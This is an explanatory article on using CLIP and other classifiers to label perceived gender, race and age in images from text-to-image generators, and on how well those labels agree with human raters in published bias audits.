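# CLIP as an automatic judge of gender, race and age in generated images, and its agreement with human raters

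## What is being measured, and how CLIP can measure it

A text-to-image model, or generator, produces a picture from a written description. The description "a photo of a doctor" does not specify gender, race or age, but the picture has to show somebody, and patterns emerge over many pictures. Since about 2022, researchers have studied these patterns as a form of social bias. They need to label the people in thousands of images, and many use an automatic classifier, here called the judge. One common judge is CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well an image and a text match.

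### From a prompt to a group share

Naik and Nushi (2023), in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, took on a task of manageable size. They wrote neutral prompts for 44 occupations, ran them through two generators (DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion), and kept the first 50 images per prompt that showed people. What fraction of each occupation's images shows women, or Black people, or people over 60? (The count of 44 comes from their account of the method. Some of their results mention 43 occupations and their printed list has 42, which matters to anyone who wants to recompute a statistic across occupations.)

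The quantity of interest is the group share:

$$\text{share of group } g = \frac{\text{images of the prompt that show } g}{\text{images of the prompt that show a person}}$$

With 50 images, one picture moves the share by two percentage points, and chance typically moves it more. If a generator produces women half the time, the share of women in a sample of 50 will typically differ from 50% by about seven points. Researchers then compare the share with a reference, such as labour statistics, an equal split, or the same generator after an attempt to fix it.

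For the neutral prompts, Naik and Nushi had three crowdworkers label each image, at an average of $12 an hour. Two generators, 44 prompts and 50 images per prompt make 4,400 images and 13,200 viewings. At half a minute per viewing (an assumption, not their figure), that is 110 hours and roughly $1,300, which a research group can afford. Explicit prompts such as "a female doctor" require far more labelling. Combining each of 44 occupations with one of two genders, seven races or two age words gives 484 prompts. With 250 images per prompt from each of two generators, human labelling would take 726,000 viewings and cost about $73,000. Naik and Nushi were able to collect 250 images for each explicit prompt because an automatic judge labelled them.

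More recent audits rely even more on the automatic judge. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) used each of three generators to make 100 images for each of 150 prompts, 45,000 in all. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that can answer questions about images, assigned the race labels. Two members of the team checked 300 of the labels by hand, fewer than 1%.

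The judge's mistakes then carry over into every later claim. If one of 50 images of roofers shows a woman, a judge that labels one man in twenty as a woman will add two or three false women, and the measured share of women will be about 7% instead of 2%. Naik and Nushi report that 5% of DALL-E 2's images for prompts like "male childcare worker" showed women. A judge that mislabels 5% of men would produce the same figure even if every image followed the prompt. The finding may still be true, but interpreting it requires knowing the judge's error rate on that kind of picture.

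### How CLIP compares an image with a sentence

CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder takes the pixels of a picture and returns a list of numbers; the text encoder takes a piece of text and returns a list of the same length. Such a list is an embedding. In the version called ViT-L/14 it has 768 entries, so one can picture it as an arrow in a space of 768 dimensions. The single entries have no agreed meaning. What carries the information is which arrows point in similar directions, and cosine similarity measures that. For an image embedding $u$ and a text embedding $v$,

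$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}=\frac{\sum_k u_k v_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k u_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k v_k^2}}$$

The value is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A toy case with two entries: if the image is (3, 4), "a photo of a woman" is (4, 3) and "a photo of a man" is (5, 0), the similarities are 24/25 = 0.96 and 15/25 = 0.60. The image lies closer to "woman". (Real CLIP similarities lie much closer together than these.)

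Nothing about two separate networks makes their outputs comparable. Training does that. OpenAI gathered 400 million images from the internet together with the text that accompanied each one, and set the model a matching task. As OpenAI's *CLIP*, the company's announcement of the model, describes it, the model gets an image and 32,768 randomly sampled snippets of text, and has to predict which snippet really belonged to the image. For image $i$ in a batch of pairs, the penalty to minimise is

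$$-\log\frac{\exp(\cos(u_i,v_i)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(u_i,v_j)/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$, the temperature, is a small positive number that sets how much a difference in similarity counts. The penalty is low when the image's own text is far closer to it than all the other texts are. A matching term runs the other way, from each text to all the images. Lowering both pulls true pairs together and pushes false pairs apart.

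CLIP learns to recognise gender from captions, without being given gender labels. Many captions mention a woman, a bride, a grandfather or a boy, so encoding whether the picture shows one helps the model a lot when it has to find the right caption among 32,768. Images of women therefore end up near texts about women. After training, a user can write the candidate texts. OpenAI's example is sorting dogs from cats by checking whether "a photo of a dog" or "a photo of a cat" is the more likely match for an image. If the user replaces "dog" and "cat" with "woman" and "man", CLIP becomes a judge of gender. This is called zero-shot classification because it requires no training on labelled examples. Adding a category takes one sentence, whereas an ordinary classifier would need a new labelled dataset.

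Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026), in *GLEaN*, followed this whole procedure to tabulate gender shares in Stable Diffusion XL's images for 40 prompts. They computed the cosine similarity between each image and eight descriptions, four for each gender, assigned the image the gender with the higher score, and calculated the share of each prompt's images assigned to each gender. They chose CLIP over DeepFace, a set of models trained on faces, reasoning that CLIP's broader training carries over better to images in different styles.

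Researchers still use CLIP, released in 2021, to label generated images in 2026. A survey by Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, names CLIP as its example of the tools that do this at scale. However, *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) compares CLIP with two face classifiers and chooses one of those instead, because CLIP had trouble with race, though not with gender. A plausible reason is that the English captions in CLIP's training data routinely indicate a person's gender through nouns and pronouns but seldom mention race.

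The matching task also explains how a CLIP label can go wrong. "A photo of a woman" lies near whatever tended to accompany such captions online, including clothes, hair and jobs. In *Evaluating CLIP*, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) gave the model pictures of members of the US Congress and a list of 300 occupations. The most probable labels were sensible for both genders ("lawmaker", "legislator"), but the improbable ones included "nanny" and "housekeeper" for women and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. Such associations can distort an audit of occupations. If housekeepers and women lie close together in the embedding space, CLIP may label an ambiguous figure with a mop as a woman, and the audit will wrongly attribute CLIP's stereotype to the image generator.

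Many generators use CLIP's text encoder to process the prompt, so the generator and the judge may share an association between a job and a gender. How much this distorts the labels has to be measured, which is a good reason to test the judge on generated images. Results on photographs can't settle the question, even though CLIP does well on them. Alonso-Fernandez, Hernandez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking CLIP for Zero-Shot Face and Periocular Gender Estimation*, measured 95.54% accuracy on 11,299 frontal photographs of real faces.

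### Perceived attributes, and the categories on offer

Evaluations of generated images can measure only perceived attributes, meaning those a viewer ascribes to the figure. *Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) points out that depictions of fictive humans have no inherent gender or ethnicity. A real person in a photograph could tell us their gender and ethnicity, and might prove every viewer wrong, but a generated figure has no ancestry or gender identity to report. The human label, usually the majority choice among several raters, therefore serves as the correct answer.

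Human labels are a slightly unreliable reference. When two team members in the audit by Mucher and colleagues labelled race in the same 300 images, their kappa was 0.786, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, so no judge could agree perfectly with both. The worst disagreements concerned Hispanic people, whom the raters and Gemini often could not distinguish from White people. This is unsurprising because "Hispanic" refers to origin and doesn't imply a particular appearance.

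Labelling requires a list of categories, and studies choose different ones. Naik and Nushi used two genders, seven races (White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino) and four age bands (minors, 18–40, 40–60 and over 60). The races come from FairFace, a dataset of 108,501 face photographs labelled by gender, race and age; the classifier trained on it has the same name. FairFace's own age bands are narrower, and one of them, 10–19, includes both minors and adults. Mucher and colleagues used White, Black, Asian, Hispanic and "Other", so people of Indian and Korean descent share a label, while Native Americans and Pacific Islanders have no label of their own. *Embedding Arithmetic* uses four races (white, black, asian and indian).

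Some of these gaps come from the limits of the classifiers used as judges. Mucher and colleagues justify their short list partly by noting that general-purpose classifiers are most reliable for Black, Asian and White faces. An audit designed this way would miss that a generator never depicts Native Americans. All three lists also leave out people of mixed descent, although 34 of the 291 Americans whom Ding and colleagues recruited for a survey were registered as "Mixed".

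A list of two genders does something similar. Ghosh and Caliskan (2023) found in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* that Stable Diffusion's images for "person" skew male and leave out nonbinary people, and they object to treating nonbinary people as exceptions. A two-way judge could not have shown this omission, because it labels every figure as a man or a woman. Naik and Nushi concede the limitation but defend the binary as a way to see at least the familiar imbalance between men and women.

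CLIP accepts any list of descriptions, and its label is only the best match on that list. OpenAI used it to classify FairFace photographs with a list that combined race labels with a few offensive terms such as "criminal" and "animal". CLIP put about 32.3% of people aged 20 or under in the offensive categories. Adding "child" to the list cut this to about 8.7%, with the same photographs and model. A share measured with CLIP therefore depends on the list of descriptions, so a study that doesn't print its list has not fully described its method.

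### Testing single images or testing shares

Once the list is fixed and people have labelled some of the images, there are two ways to compare the judge with them. The first is the agreement rate, which is the fraction of images to which the judge and the people give the same label. The second is to calculate each group's share of a prompt's images from the judge's labels and compare it with the share calculated from the human labels. A judge may do well on either test and badly on the other.

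Suppose a set of 50 generated images of doctors shows 25 women and 25 men. A judge that mislabels five of the women and five of the men agrees with people on only 80% of the images, but it reports the correct share of women because the errors cancel. Now suppose a set of 50 images of chief executives shows two women, and another judge answers "man" every time. That judge agrees with people on 96% of the images, but it reports no women and would do the same for any other generator.

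Some published tests compare labels on single images, and others compare shares across sets of images. Mucher and colleagues compared labels on single images. *ContextBias* (2026) has raters look at ten images together, choose, for example, the dominant age range, and set a slider from 0 to 10 for how many images match. This is quick and gives a share directly, but it doesn't record which images match, so no one can calculate an image-level agreement rate from it afterwards. Naik and Nushi compared shares across occupations and personality traits, and later work tends to cite their correlations of about 0.9 and above. They used FairFace as the judge in that test. They used CLIP for a separate analysis, averaging its embeddings over images of everyday scenes to see which countries' weddings or classrooms most resemble the generator's default ones.

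The test a study needs depends on how it uses the labels. A claim that 4% of a generator's chief executives are women requires only that the overall share be accurate, even if some individual labels are wrong. Mucher and colleagues also measured average skin tone within the images labelled Black, of which one generator, Imagen 4 Fast, had produced only 172. Wrongly including one image and wrongly excluding another leaves the share unchanged but can still change the average skin tone.

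## Turning CLIP similarities into labels

CLIP returns a similarity score for each pair of image and description, but an audit needs a label for each person. Some published audits derive the label from written descriptions alone. Others compare the image with photographs of people who stated their own gender and race, or train a small classifier on CLIP's embeddings. On clear photographs, the choice of method makes little difference for gender but can make a very large difference for race.

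### One description per group

The simplest procedure is plain zero-shot classification with one description per group. If $u$ is the embedding of the image and $v_g$ that of the description for group $g$, the label is

$$\hat g=\arg\max_g\ \cos(u,v_g)$$

An image gets the label whose prompt has the highest similarity, however small the gap. If a picture of a doctor had a similarity of 0.26 to "a photo of a woman" and 0.24 to "a photo of a man", its label would be "woman". The label would be the same if the similarities were 0.2401 and 0.2400.

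The wording of a label affects CLIP's accuracy. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), who introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, note that the captions in its training data were seldom single words, and that single words are often ambiguous. In a dataset of pets, "boxer" is a breed of dog, but a text encoder could equally interpret it as an athlete. Using "A photo of a {label}" instead of the label alone raised accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, by 1.3 percentage points. Words for race are also ambiguous. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, searched web captions for "white" and "black" and found that the words overwhelmingly described clothes.

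This may be partly why the procedure does so much worse on race than on gender. On FairFace photographs, Radford and colleagues found that CLIP with written descriptions got the gender right for 95.9% of White people and 97.2% of everyone else. It got the race right for only 58.3% of White people, compared with 91.3% of everyone else. When they trained a classifier on the same kind of image embeddings using FairFace's labels, it identified 93.4% of the White faces as White. So the embeddings contain the information needed to identify White faces, but the boundary set by the written descriptions is in the wrong place.

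An error of that size could invalidate an audit by making a racially uniform set of images look diverse. Suppose a generator produces 50 pictures of chief executives, all White, and CLIP is as inaccurate on them as it was on those photographs. It would label about 29 of them White and spread the other 21 over the remaining races.

The geometry shows how this can happen. If all embeddings have length one, the rule assigns "woman" whenever

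$$u\cdot(v_{\text{woman}}-v_{\text{man}})>0$$

This is a linear classifier whose weights come from two prompts. It has no constant term to move the boundary away from zero, and nobody has checked that zero is the right place for it. If the similarity between "a photo of a man" and every picture of a person were 0.03 too high, the classifier would label the doctor above as a man, along with every other woman whose gap is below 0.03.

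The procedure's main advantage is that it needs no labelled images and almost no tuning. Anyone with the same CLIP version, images and sentences will get the same labels.

### Several descriptions and a softmax

Averaging over several descriptions makes the label less dependent on one phrase. Ding and colleagues wrote four for each gender. Here they are with invented scores for the same doctor:

| Description | Man | Woman |
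|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a man / woman" | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| "a portrait of a male / female person" | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| "a picture of a man / woman" | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| "a male face / a female face" | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Average | 0.24 | 0.26 |

With only the last pair of descriptions, the doctor would have been a man. The average over all four gives "woman". In symbols, with $n$ descriptions for group $g$,

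$$s_g=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(u,v_{g,i})$$

Radford and colleagues averaged the text embeddings instead of the scores. On ImageNet, using 80 phrasings per category raised accuracy by 3.5 points over the single phrase "A photo of a ...". This method takes little compute because each category's 80 text embeddings are averaged into one, which can be reused for every image.

Averaging the scores and averaging the text embeddings can produce different labels. Let $m_g$ be the mean of a group's text embeddings. If each embedding has length one, the average score $s_g$ equals $u\cdot m_g$, whereas the cosine similarity between the image and the mean embedding is $s_g/\lVert m_g\rVert$. The more the phrasings differ from each other, the shorter their mean, and dividing by a smaller length raises the result. Suppose the average scores are 0.240 for "man" and 0.243 for "woman", and the means have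 lengths 0.92 and 0.95. Averaging scores gives the label "woman", but averaging embeddings gives 0.261 for "man" and 0.256 for "woman", so the label becomes "man". The choice can only affect close cases, but a paper that says only that it "averaged several prompts" leaves out which average it used.

Ding and colleagues then turned the two average scores into probabilities with a softmax, a formula that makes a set of scores positive and scales them to add up to 1:

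$$p_g=\frac{\exp(s_g/\tau)}{\sum_h \exp(s_h/\tau)}$$

They set the temperature $\tau$ to 0.02. For two groups, only the gap between the scores matters:

$$p_{\text{woman}}=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(s_{\text{woman}}-s_{\text{man}})/\tau\big)}$$

For the invented doctor the gap is 0.02. At Ding and colleagues' temperature the exponent is −1 and the probability of "woman" is 73%. Other temperatures give quite different answers for the same picture:

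| Temperature | Probability of "woman" at a gap of 0.02 | Gap needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 88% | 0.022 |
| 0.02 | 73% | 0.044 |
| 0.07 | 57% | 0.154 |
| 1 | 50.5% | 2.197 |

Solving the formula for the gap gives the last column, $\tau\ln 9$. The bottom row shows the result of applying a softmax to the raw similarities without scaling them. No image could reach 90% in that row, because two cosine similarities can differ by at most 2. A rule such as "we kept images with at least 90% confidence" therefore can't be interpreted unless the paper states the temperature.

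No temperature is obviously correct. CLIP learned its own in training, starting from 0.07, and Radford and colleagues did not let it fall below 0.01. But CLIP was trained to pick one caption out of 32,768, and a temperature that suits this task may not give accurate probabilities for a choice between two genders. Ding and colleagues give the example of an image scored 92.3% male and 7.7% female, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.05 between the two similarities. At a temperature of 0.01, the same image would have been scored 99.3% male. One has to compare many "92.3%" labels with human labels to find out how often they are right.

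Their gender shares don't have this problem. They labelled each image with the more probable gender and counted the labels, and the more probable gender is the one with the higher average score at any temperature. If they had averaged the probabilities instead, the shares would depend on the temperature. Fifty images exactly like the invented doctor would then show 73% women at a temperature of 0.02 and 88% at 0.01, while counting gives 100% at both.

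### Leaving doubtful images without a label

The method described so far labels every image, even one that shows a figure from behind or no person at all. This can make CLIP's labels look more certain than they are. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) ran CLIP and FairFace on 1,832 generated faces, using four race categories. FairFace's label fell outside the four for 2.5% of the faces, while CLIP's never did because it had only those four to choose from.

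One remedy is to add a description for doubtful cases. Bansal, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *How well can Text-to-Image Generative Models understand Ethical Natural Language Interventions?*, tested whether phrases such as "irrespective of their gender" in a prompt make a generator's images more varied. Their judge worked in two stages:

1. Discard the image if it is closer to "a photo of an object" than to "a photo of a person".
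2. Compare the rest with "A photo of a person who looks like a man", the same sentence with "woman", and "A photo of a person with an uncertain gender", and take the highest.

They left the uncertain images out of their score, which for a single prompt is the difference between the numbers of men and women divided by their sum. This can skew the score. With 30 men, 10 women and 10 uncertain images, the score is 20/40 = 0.5. If human raters would have labeled all ten uncertain images as women, it should have been 10/50 = 0.2. A paper that uses this procedure needs to report how many images it labeled uncertain.

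The first stage seems sensible, since objects and people look very different. The "uncertain" description is more doubtful. On the web, "uncertain gender" may well have appeared with articles about gender identity more often than with pictures of blurred or turned-away figures. Also, if an image has a similarity of about 0.25 to both "man" and "woman" but only 0.22 to the "uncertain" sentence, it will be labeled with whichever gender scores slightly higher, even though it is highly ambiguous.

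A confidence threshold measures the ambiguity directly. The judge gives a label only if the highest probability reaches some value $t$, which for two groups means

$$|s_{\text{woman}}-s_{\text{man}}|\ \ge\ \tau\ln\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The right-hand side is a minimum gap, so a paper could state the gap and leave out the temperature. A strict threshold removes the hard images, which makes the judge look better on those that remain.

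The choice of threshold can also change a finding, such as whether a label is applied to only one gender. In a second version of their test on members of Congress, Agarwal and colleagues used labels that three commercial image-recognition services had returned for the same pictures. They accepted every label above a certain probability, so one picture could have several. "Executive" appeared only for men with a cut-off of 4%, but for both men and women with a cut-off of 0.5%.

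### How the list of labels changes the result

When Agarwal and colleagues added "child" to their list with offensive labels, the effect differed greatly by age. The original list, which they applied to 10,000 photographs, had 21 labels: seven races for each of two genders, three labels related to crime, and four for animals. Radford and colleagues give the share of people with a crime or animal label:

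| Age | Original list | With "child" added |
|---|---|---|
| 3–9 | 35.0% | 4.3% |
| 10–19 | 29.5% | 14.7% |
| 20–29 | 16.3% | 15.0% |
| 30–39 | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| Over 70 | 10.4% | 9.4% |

The rates for young children fell sharply, while those for adults barely changed. This is probably because the original list had no good description of a child. The labels for men and women fitted a six-year-old poorly, so an unrelated label could score higher. The 35% was therefore partly a product of the list, although about one adult in seven still received an offensive label even with "child" on it.

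Adding a new description leaves all the old similarities unchanged, so it can take images away from the old labels but can't move an image from one old label to another. For example, adding "Middle Eastern" to a race audit's list of four races can only lower the counts of the original four or leave them the same. Which count falls most depends on the labels CLIP had been assigning to Middle Eastern figures, which a test on the four-race list can't show.

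Gender lists have the same weakness on a smaller scale. Ding and colleagues included the prompt "an orphan", which presumably produces many pictures of children, but half of their descriptions contain the word "man" or "woman". The mismatch is the same for both genders, so it may cancel out. Adding "a photo of a boy" and "a photo of a girl" would be an easy way to check.

### Finding the nearest labelled faces

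CLIP can also label generated faces without written descriptions, by comparing them with labeled photographs. The Chicago Face Database contains photographs of people with their self-reported gender and race. If a generated face is close to the photographs of Black women in the embedding space, it can take their label.

Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, used 100 photographs each of people who identified as Asian, Black and White. They averaged the CLIP embeddings of each group and gave a generated image the group whose average was closest:

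$$c_g=\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}u_i,\qquad \hat g=\arg\max_g\ \cos(u,c_g)$$

They did not claim to find a figure's "true" race or gender. The procedure only shows which real group CLIP represents most similarly.

Hong and colleagues adapted the method for a different task, an audit of photographs and other images from the web that serve as training data. When they plotted the embeddings of the Chicago faces, people of the same gender and race formed several separate clusters. The average of such a group can lie between the clusters, where there are no faces at all. They therefore looked at individual neighbours:

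1. Compute the CLIP embeddings of the photographs of 597 people in the database.
2. Crop the new image to the face.
3. Find the seven closest photographs for gender and, separately, the five closest for race.
4. Assign the most common label among these neighbours, and use its share as the confidence.

$$p_g=\frac{\text{number of the } k \text{ nearest photographs with label } g}{k}$$

This confidence value needs no temperature and is easy to interpret. If six of the seven nearest faces belong to women, it is 6/7, or 86%. Requiring all seven neighbours to agree gives a simple, strict rule. When Hong and colleagues applied it, 5,514 of about 11,000 web images kept a gender label, and 95.4% of those labels matched Amazon's commercial face classifier, Rekognition. They checked the 254 disagreements by eye and sided with the neighbours more often than with Rekognition.

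On 160 photographs held back from the database, the method got gender right every time and race right in 90.6% of cases, but its accuracy on race was only 65.0% for Latino women. Assuming the photographs were split evenly across four races and two genders, that is 13 out of 20, and with so few faces the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. The weakness is still believable, since human raters have similar trouble with Hispanic figures. Self-reported labels may make it worse, because they record how the women identify rather than how they look to others.

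The high overall figures are probably somewhat inflated. Hong and colleagues chose the numbers seven and five because they worked best on held-out photographs, apparently the same ones used to calculate those figures. The Chicago portraits are also studio photographs taken under uniform conditions, so each test face closely matched some of the reference faces in lighting and pose, whereas a generated image of a plumber under a sink would have no such match.

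Still, the method has an advantage over sentences because it doesn't depend on what the word "white" usually describes in a caption, and cropping to the face removes much of the clothing and scenery that might suggest a gender. But it needs a face detector, which will fail on some images, and a well-balanced reference set. A race with twice as many reference photographs as the others is more likely to supply the nearest five. Bianchi and colleagues avoided this by taking 100 photographs from each group.

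### Training a classifier on sentences

The last procedure trains a classifier but needs no labelled images. In *Auditing Gender Presentation Differences in Text-to-Image Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) studied how image generators dress women and men. They object to inferring gender from a figure's appearance, so they put "a woman" or "a man" in the prompt and checked the images for 15 items such as a dress, a tie or boots. For each item, they calculated how much more often it appeared on women than on men.

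Plain CLIP similarity worked poorly for detecting clothes. A judge of gender can compare an image's similarity to "woman" and "man", but "a dress" has no natural opposite, and the researchers found that "not a dress" doesn't work as one. They tried averaging the similarity to "a dress" separately over all images of women and all images of men, and then tried a calibrated version that first subtracts each image's similarity to "an object". Even the calibrated scores depended on gender as well as clothes. For jeans, the average score differed by 0.040 between images with and without them, but also by 0.013 between women and men who all wore jeans. As a result, a group of four women, three of them in jeans, scored about the same as a group of four men all in jeans.

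Their solution relies on the fact that CLIP places texts and images in the same space:

1. Write 48 sentences that mention the item, such as "A woman in a dress sitting at a table", and 48 that are identical except that the item is missing.
2. Compute their text embeddings $v$.
3. Fit a logistic regression, which finds weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that separate the two sets.
4. Apply the same $w$ and $b$ to the embedding $u$ of an image.

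$$p(\text{item}\mid u)=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-(w\cdot u+b))}$$

The results are averages over ten training runs, each with a different random seed. The human label for each image is the majority vote of three crowdworkers.

To compare the methods, Zhang and colleagues used Kendall's tau, a correlation of rankings. It takes every pair of cases, checks whether the automatic scores and the human labels put the two in the same order, and subtracts the share of pairs in opposite order from the share in the same order. Because each generator offered only 15 real differences, they also built 450 to 600 artificial cases per generator by drawing groups of labelled images in which an item was more common among one gender by a chosen amount. On these, the trained classifiers did better for all three generators:

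| Generator | Plain similarity | Calibrated similarity | Trained on sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogView2 | 0.526 | 0.549 | 0.590 |
| DALL-E 2 | 0.709 | 0.730 | 0.780 |
| Stable Diffusion | 0.665 | 0.704 | 0.748 |

The improvement is steady but moderate, and the Stable Diffusion row may be slightly inflated because Zhang and colleagues chose their settings on those cases. The results were more erratic on the real differences. Tau rose from 0.348 to 0.638 for Stable Diffusion with no clothing in the prompt, but fell from 0.309 to 0.232 for DALL-E 2 with the item named in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues suspect that many of the differences there were too close to zero for any method to rank.

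They also ranked whole generators by the total size of their gender differences. Tau was 0.47 with plain similarity, 0.73 with calibration and 1.00 with the classifiers. This improvement rests on only 15 pairs, because the ranking has six entries (three generators, each with two kinds of prompt). The three values correspond to 11, 13 and 15 pairs in the right order.

The two sets of sentences must differ only in whether they include the item. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the sentences that lacked the item with random captions, tau for DALL-E 2 fell from 0.780 to 0.584. The classifier could then separate the sets by topic, without learning as much about what a dress is.

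The same method could train a classifier for race or age from pairs of sentences, though Zhang and colleagues tested it only on clothes and accessories. For images containing the item, their classifiers typically gave probabilities of 0.7–0.8 for ties but 0.6–0.7 for shirts. Text and image embeddings don't line up perfectly, so a boundary fitted to sentences may be slightly misplaced for images. This matters little for ranking differences in the same item, but much more for estimating a group's share of the images, which depends on how many fall on each side of the boundary.

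Training on labelled photographs avoids that mismatch but requires the photographs. The FairFace results of Radford and colleagues suggest that it is most worthwhile for race. For White faces, replacing written descriptions with a classifier trained on FairFace's labels raised accuracy on race from 58.3% to 93.4%, but on gender only from 95.9% to 96.5% and on age from 57.1% to 63.8%.

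## Building the test set: which images to keep and how people label them

Testing any of these procedures requires generated images that people have labelled, but some images can't be labelled. For example, plain CLIP will assign a gender to an image of an empty truck, though no person would.

### Images that nobody can label

Naik and Nushi dropped occupations whose images were hard to label. Prompts for garbage collectors and truck drivers tended to produce containers and trucks instead of people, photographers had cameras in front of their faces, and tax collectors were caricatures with no clear race or age. Their age results still mention truck drivers and tax collectors, however, so some of these occupations must have stayed in. For personality traits, they dropped Stable Diffusion entirely because more than half of its images for some traits showed no human.

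This is defensible, but it limits the findings to occupations that a generator depicts with a visible face. Jobs that involve vehicles, masks or heavy equipment are the most likely to be left out, and men hold most of those jobs.

Careful prompts prevent some labeling problems. Mucher and colleagues asked for a photorealistic portrait of exactly one person facing the camera, in the style of an ID photo. The resulting pictures are easy for both people and the automatic judge to label. But accuracy on these portraits is weak evidence of accuracy on people in busy scenes, which many users of image generators ask for.

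Images with several people need their own rule. CLIP compares the whole picture with each description, so a male patient next to a female nurse can change the nurse's label. One option is to discard these images. Another is to label only the main person in each image. *BiasIG* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) took this approach and had annotators label the primary subject. This keeps more images, but it only works if CLIP's label and the annotators' labels describe the same person.

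### Seven judges and 6,000 images

*Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (Lyu, Yang et al., 2025) is the most thorough test of how unusable images affect an audit. People labeled every generated image, including the failures, which made it possible to see how each judge handled an image with nobody in it.

The test set started from 100 words: 40 professions, 30 personality traits, and ten each of activities, objects and places. Each word went into a prompt such as "a photo of one real person who is a lawyer". Three generators (Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3 and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0) made 20 images per prompt, 6,000 in all. Three of the researchers settled the labelling rules on a trial set of 150 images. Two annotators then independently labelled every image as male, female, low quality or "other". Their agreement had a kappa of 0.86,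 and they then discussed the images they disagreed on.

"Low quality" covered any image from which the annotators could not infer a gender because it showed nobody, several people, or someone whose face was hidden or blurred. Although every prompt included the words "one real person", 12.48% of the images were low quality. The rate ranged from 7.2% for Stable Diffusion 3 to 18.3% for Stable Diffusion XL.

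Lyu and colleagues used two scores. For a prompt with $n_m$ usable images of men and $n_f$ of women, the prompt bias score is

$$b=\frac{n_m-n_f}{n_m+n_f}$$

It is 1 if all the images show men, −1 if all show women, and −0.2 for eight men and twelve women. The model bias score ignores the direction and averages over all $N$ prompts, where $b_i$ is the score of prompt $i$:

$$B=\frac{|b_1|+|b_2|+\dots+|b_N|}{N}$$

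Based on the human labels, Stable Diffusion XL scored 0.752, Stable Diffusion 3 scored 0.730 and Dreamlike scored 0.631. In 95 of the 300 combinations of prompt and generator, every usable image showed a man.

The model bias score uses absolute values, so chance can only push it up from zero. A generator that produces men and women with equal probability would score about 0.18 on average with 20 images per prompt, and 0.5 with three. A judge that discards most of the images will therefore tend to produce a higher score, even if all its labels are correct.

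The table below compares the judges. The error per prompt is the average absolute difference between a prompt's bias score computed from the judge's labels and its score computed from the human labels. The range covers the three generators. The last row is a repaired version of CLIP that Lyu and colleagues built after seeing the other results.

| Judge | Usable images kept | Unusable images removed | Accuracy on men | Accuracy on women | Error per prompt |
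|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100% | 0% | 97.45% | 90.15% | 0.098–0.150 |
| CLIP, 90% threshold | 19.06% | 98.13% | 99.72% | 94.27% | 0.443–0.526 |
| CLIP, "uncertain" option | 66.20% | 45.13% | 96.47% | 37.38% | 0.257–0.532 |
| BLIP-2 | 63.70% | 38.32% | 98.82% | 88.33% | 0.188–0.298 |
| Face++ (two generators) | 97.94% | 71.24% | 98.12% | 77.06% | 0.112–0.175 |
| MiVOLO | 98.90% | 14.95% | 98.80% | 81.44% | 0.073–0.209 |
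| FairFace | 98.44% | 71.56% | 98.69% | 88.26% | 0.053–0.108 |
| CLIP, repaired | 97.54% | 82.91% | 98.95% | 92.38% | 0.048–0.073 |

(BLIP-2 is a model that answers questions about images. Face++ is a commercial service and MiVOLO a specialised classifier of age and gender. Face++ returned no predictions for Stable Diffusion 3.)

Plain CLIP labelled 95.45% of the usable images correctly but removed none of the unusable ones. The prompt score changes twice as much as the share of women, so CLIP's error of 0.098 to 0.150 per prompt corresponds to 5 to 7.5 percentage points in that share.

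CLIP also understated the model bias score of all three generators, by 8.78% for Stable Diffusion XL, 4.91% for Dreamlike and 3.97% for Stable Diffusion 3, which is also their order by share of unusable images. Unusable images can lower the score when CLIP assigns them a gender. Suppose a prompt produces 16 pictures of men and four of empty offices. The human labels give a score of 1, but if CLIP labels two of the offices "man" and two "woman", the score becomes (18 − 2)/20 = 0.8. Three generators are too few to prove the connection, but the pattern is what one would expect if unusable images lowered the scores.

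### Why the 90% threshold failed

The version with a threshold follows a procedure by Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), who reported 98% agreement with human labels. When Lyu and colleagues tested this version, it was 98.2% accurate on the images it kept, but it discarded about four fifths of the usable ones.

It is not entirely clear what the 90% refers to. According to the supplement, the procedure first discards images in which a face detector finds no face, then those for which CLIP's "confidence level" is below 90%. The supplement gives no formula for this level. It was presumably a softmax at the model's own temperature, since neither a raw cosine similarity nor a softmax over unscaled similarities would reach 90%. If that temperature was 0.01, an image needed a gap of at least 0.022 between its similarities to "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female". The 19.06% reflects the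 combined effect of the face detector and the threshold, so the threshold may not be solely responsible.

About 1,000 images remained, or three to four per prompt for each generator. Having so few images per prompt greatly inflates the model bias score, especially for a generator whose images for each prompt are fairly balanced. This probably explains much of the worst result, which was for Dreamlike, the least biased of the three generators. The procedure gave it a score of 0.801 instead of 0.631, which overstated its bias by 26.95% and ranked it as more biased than Stable Diffusion 3.

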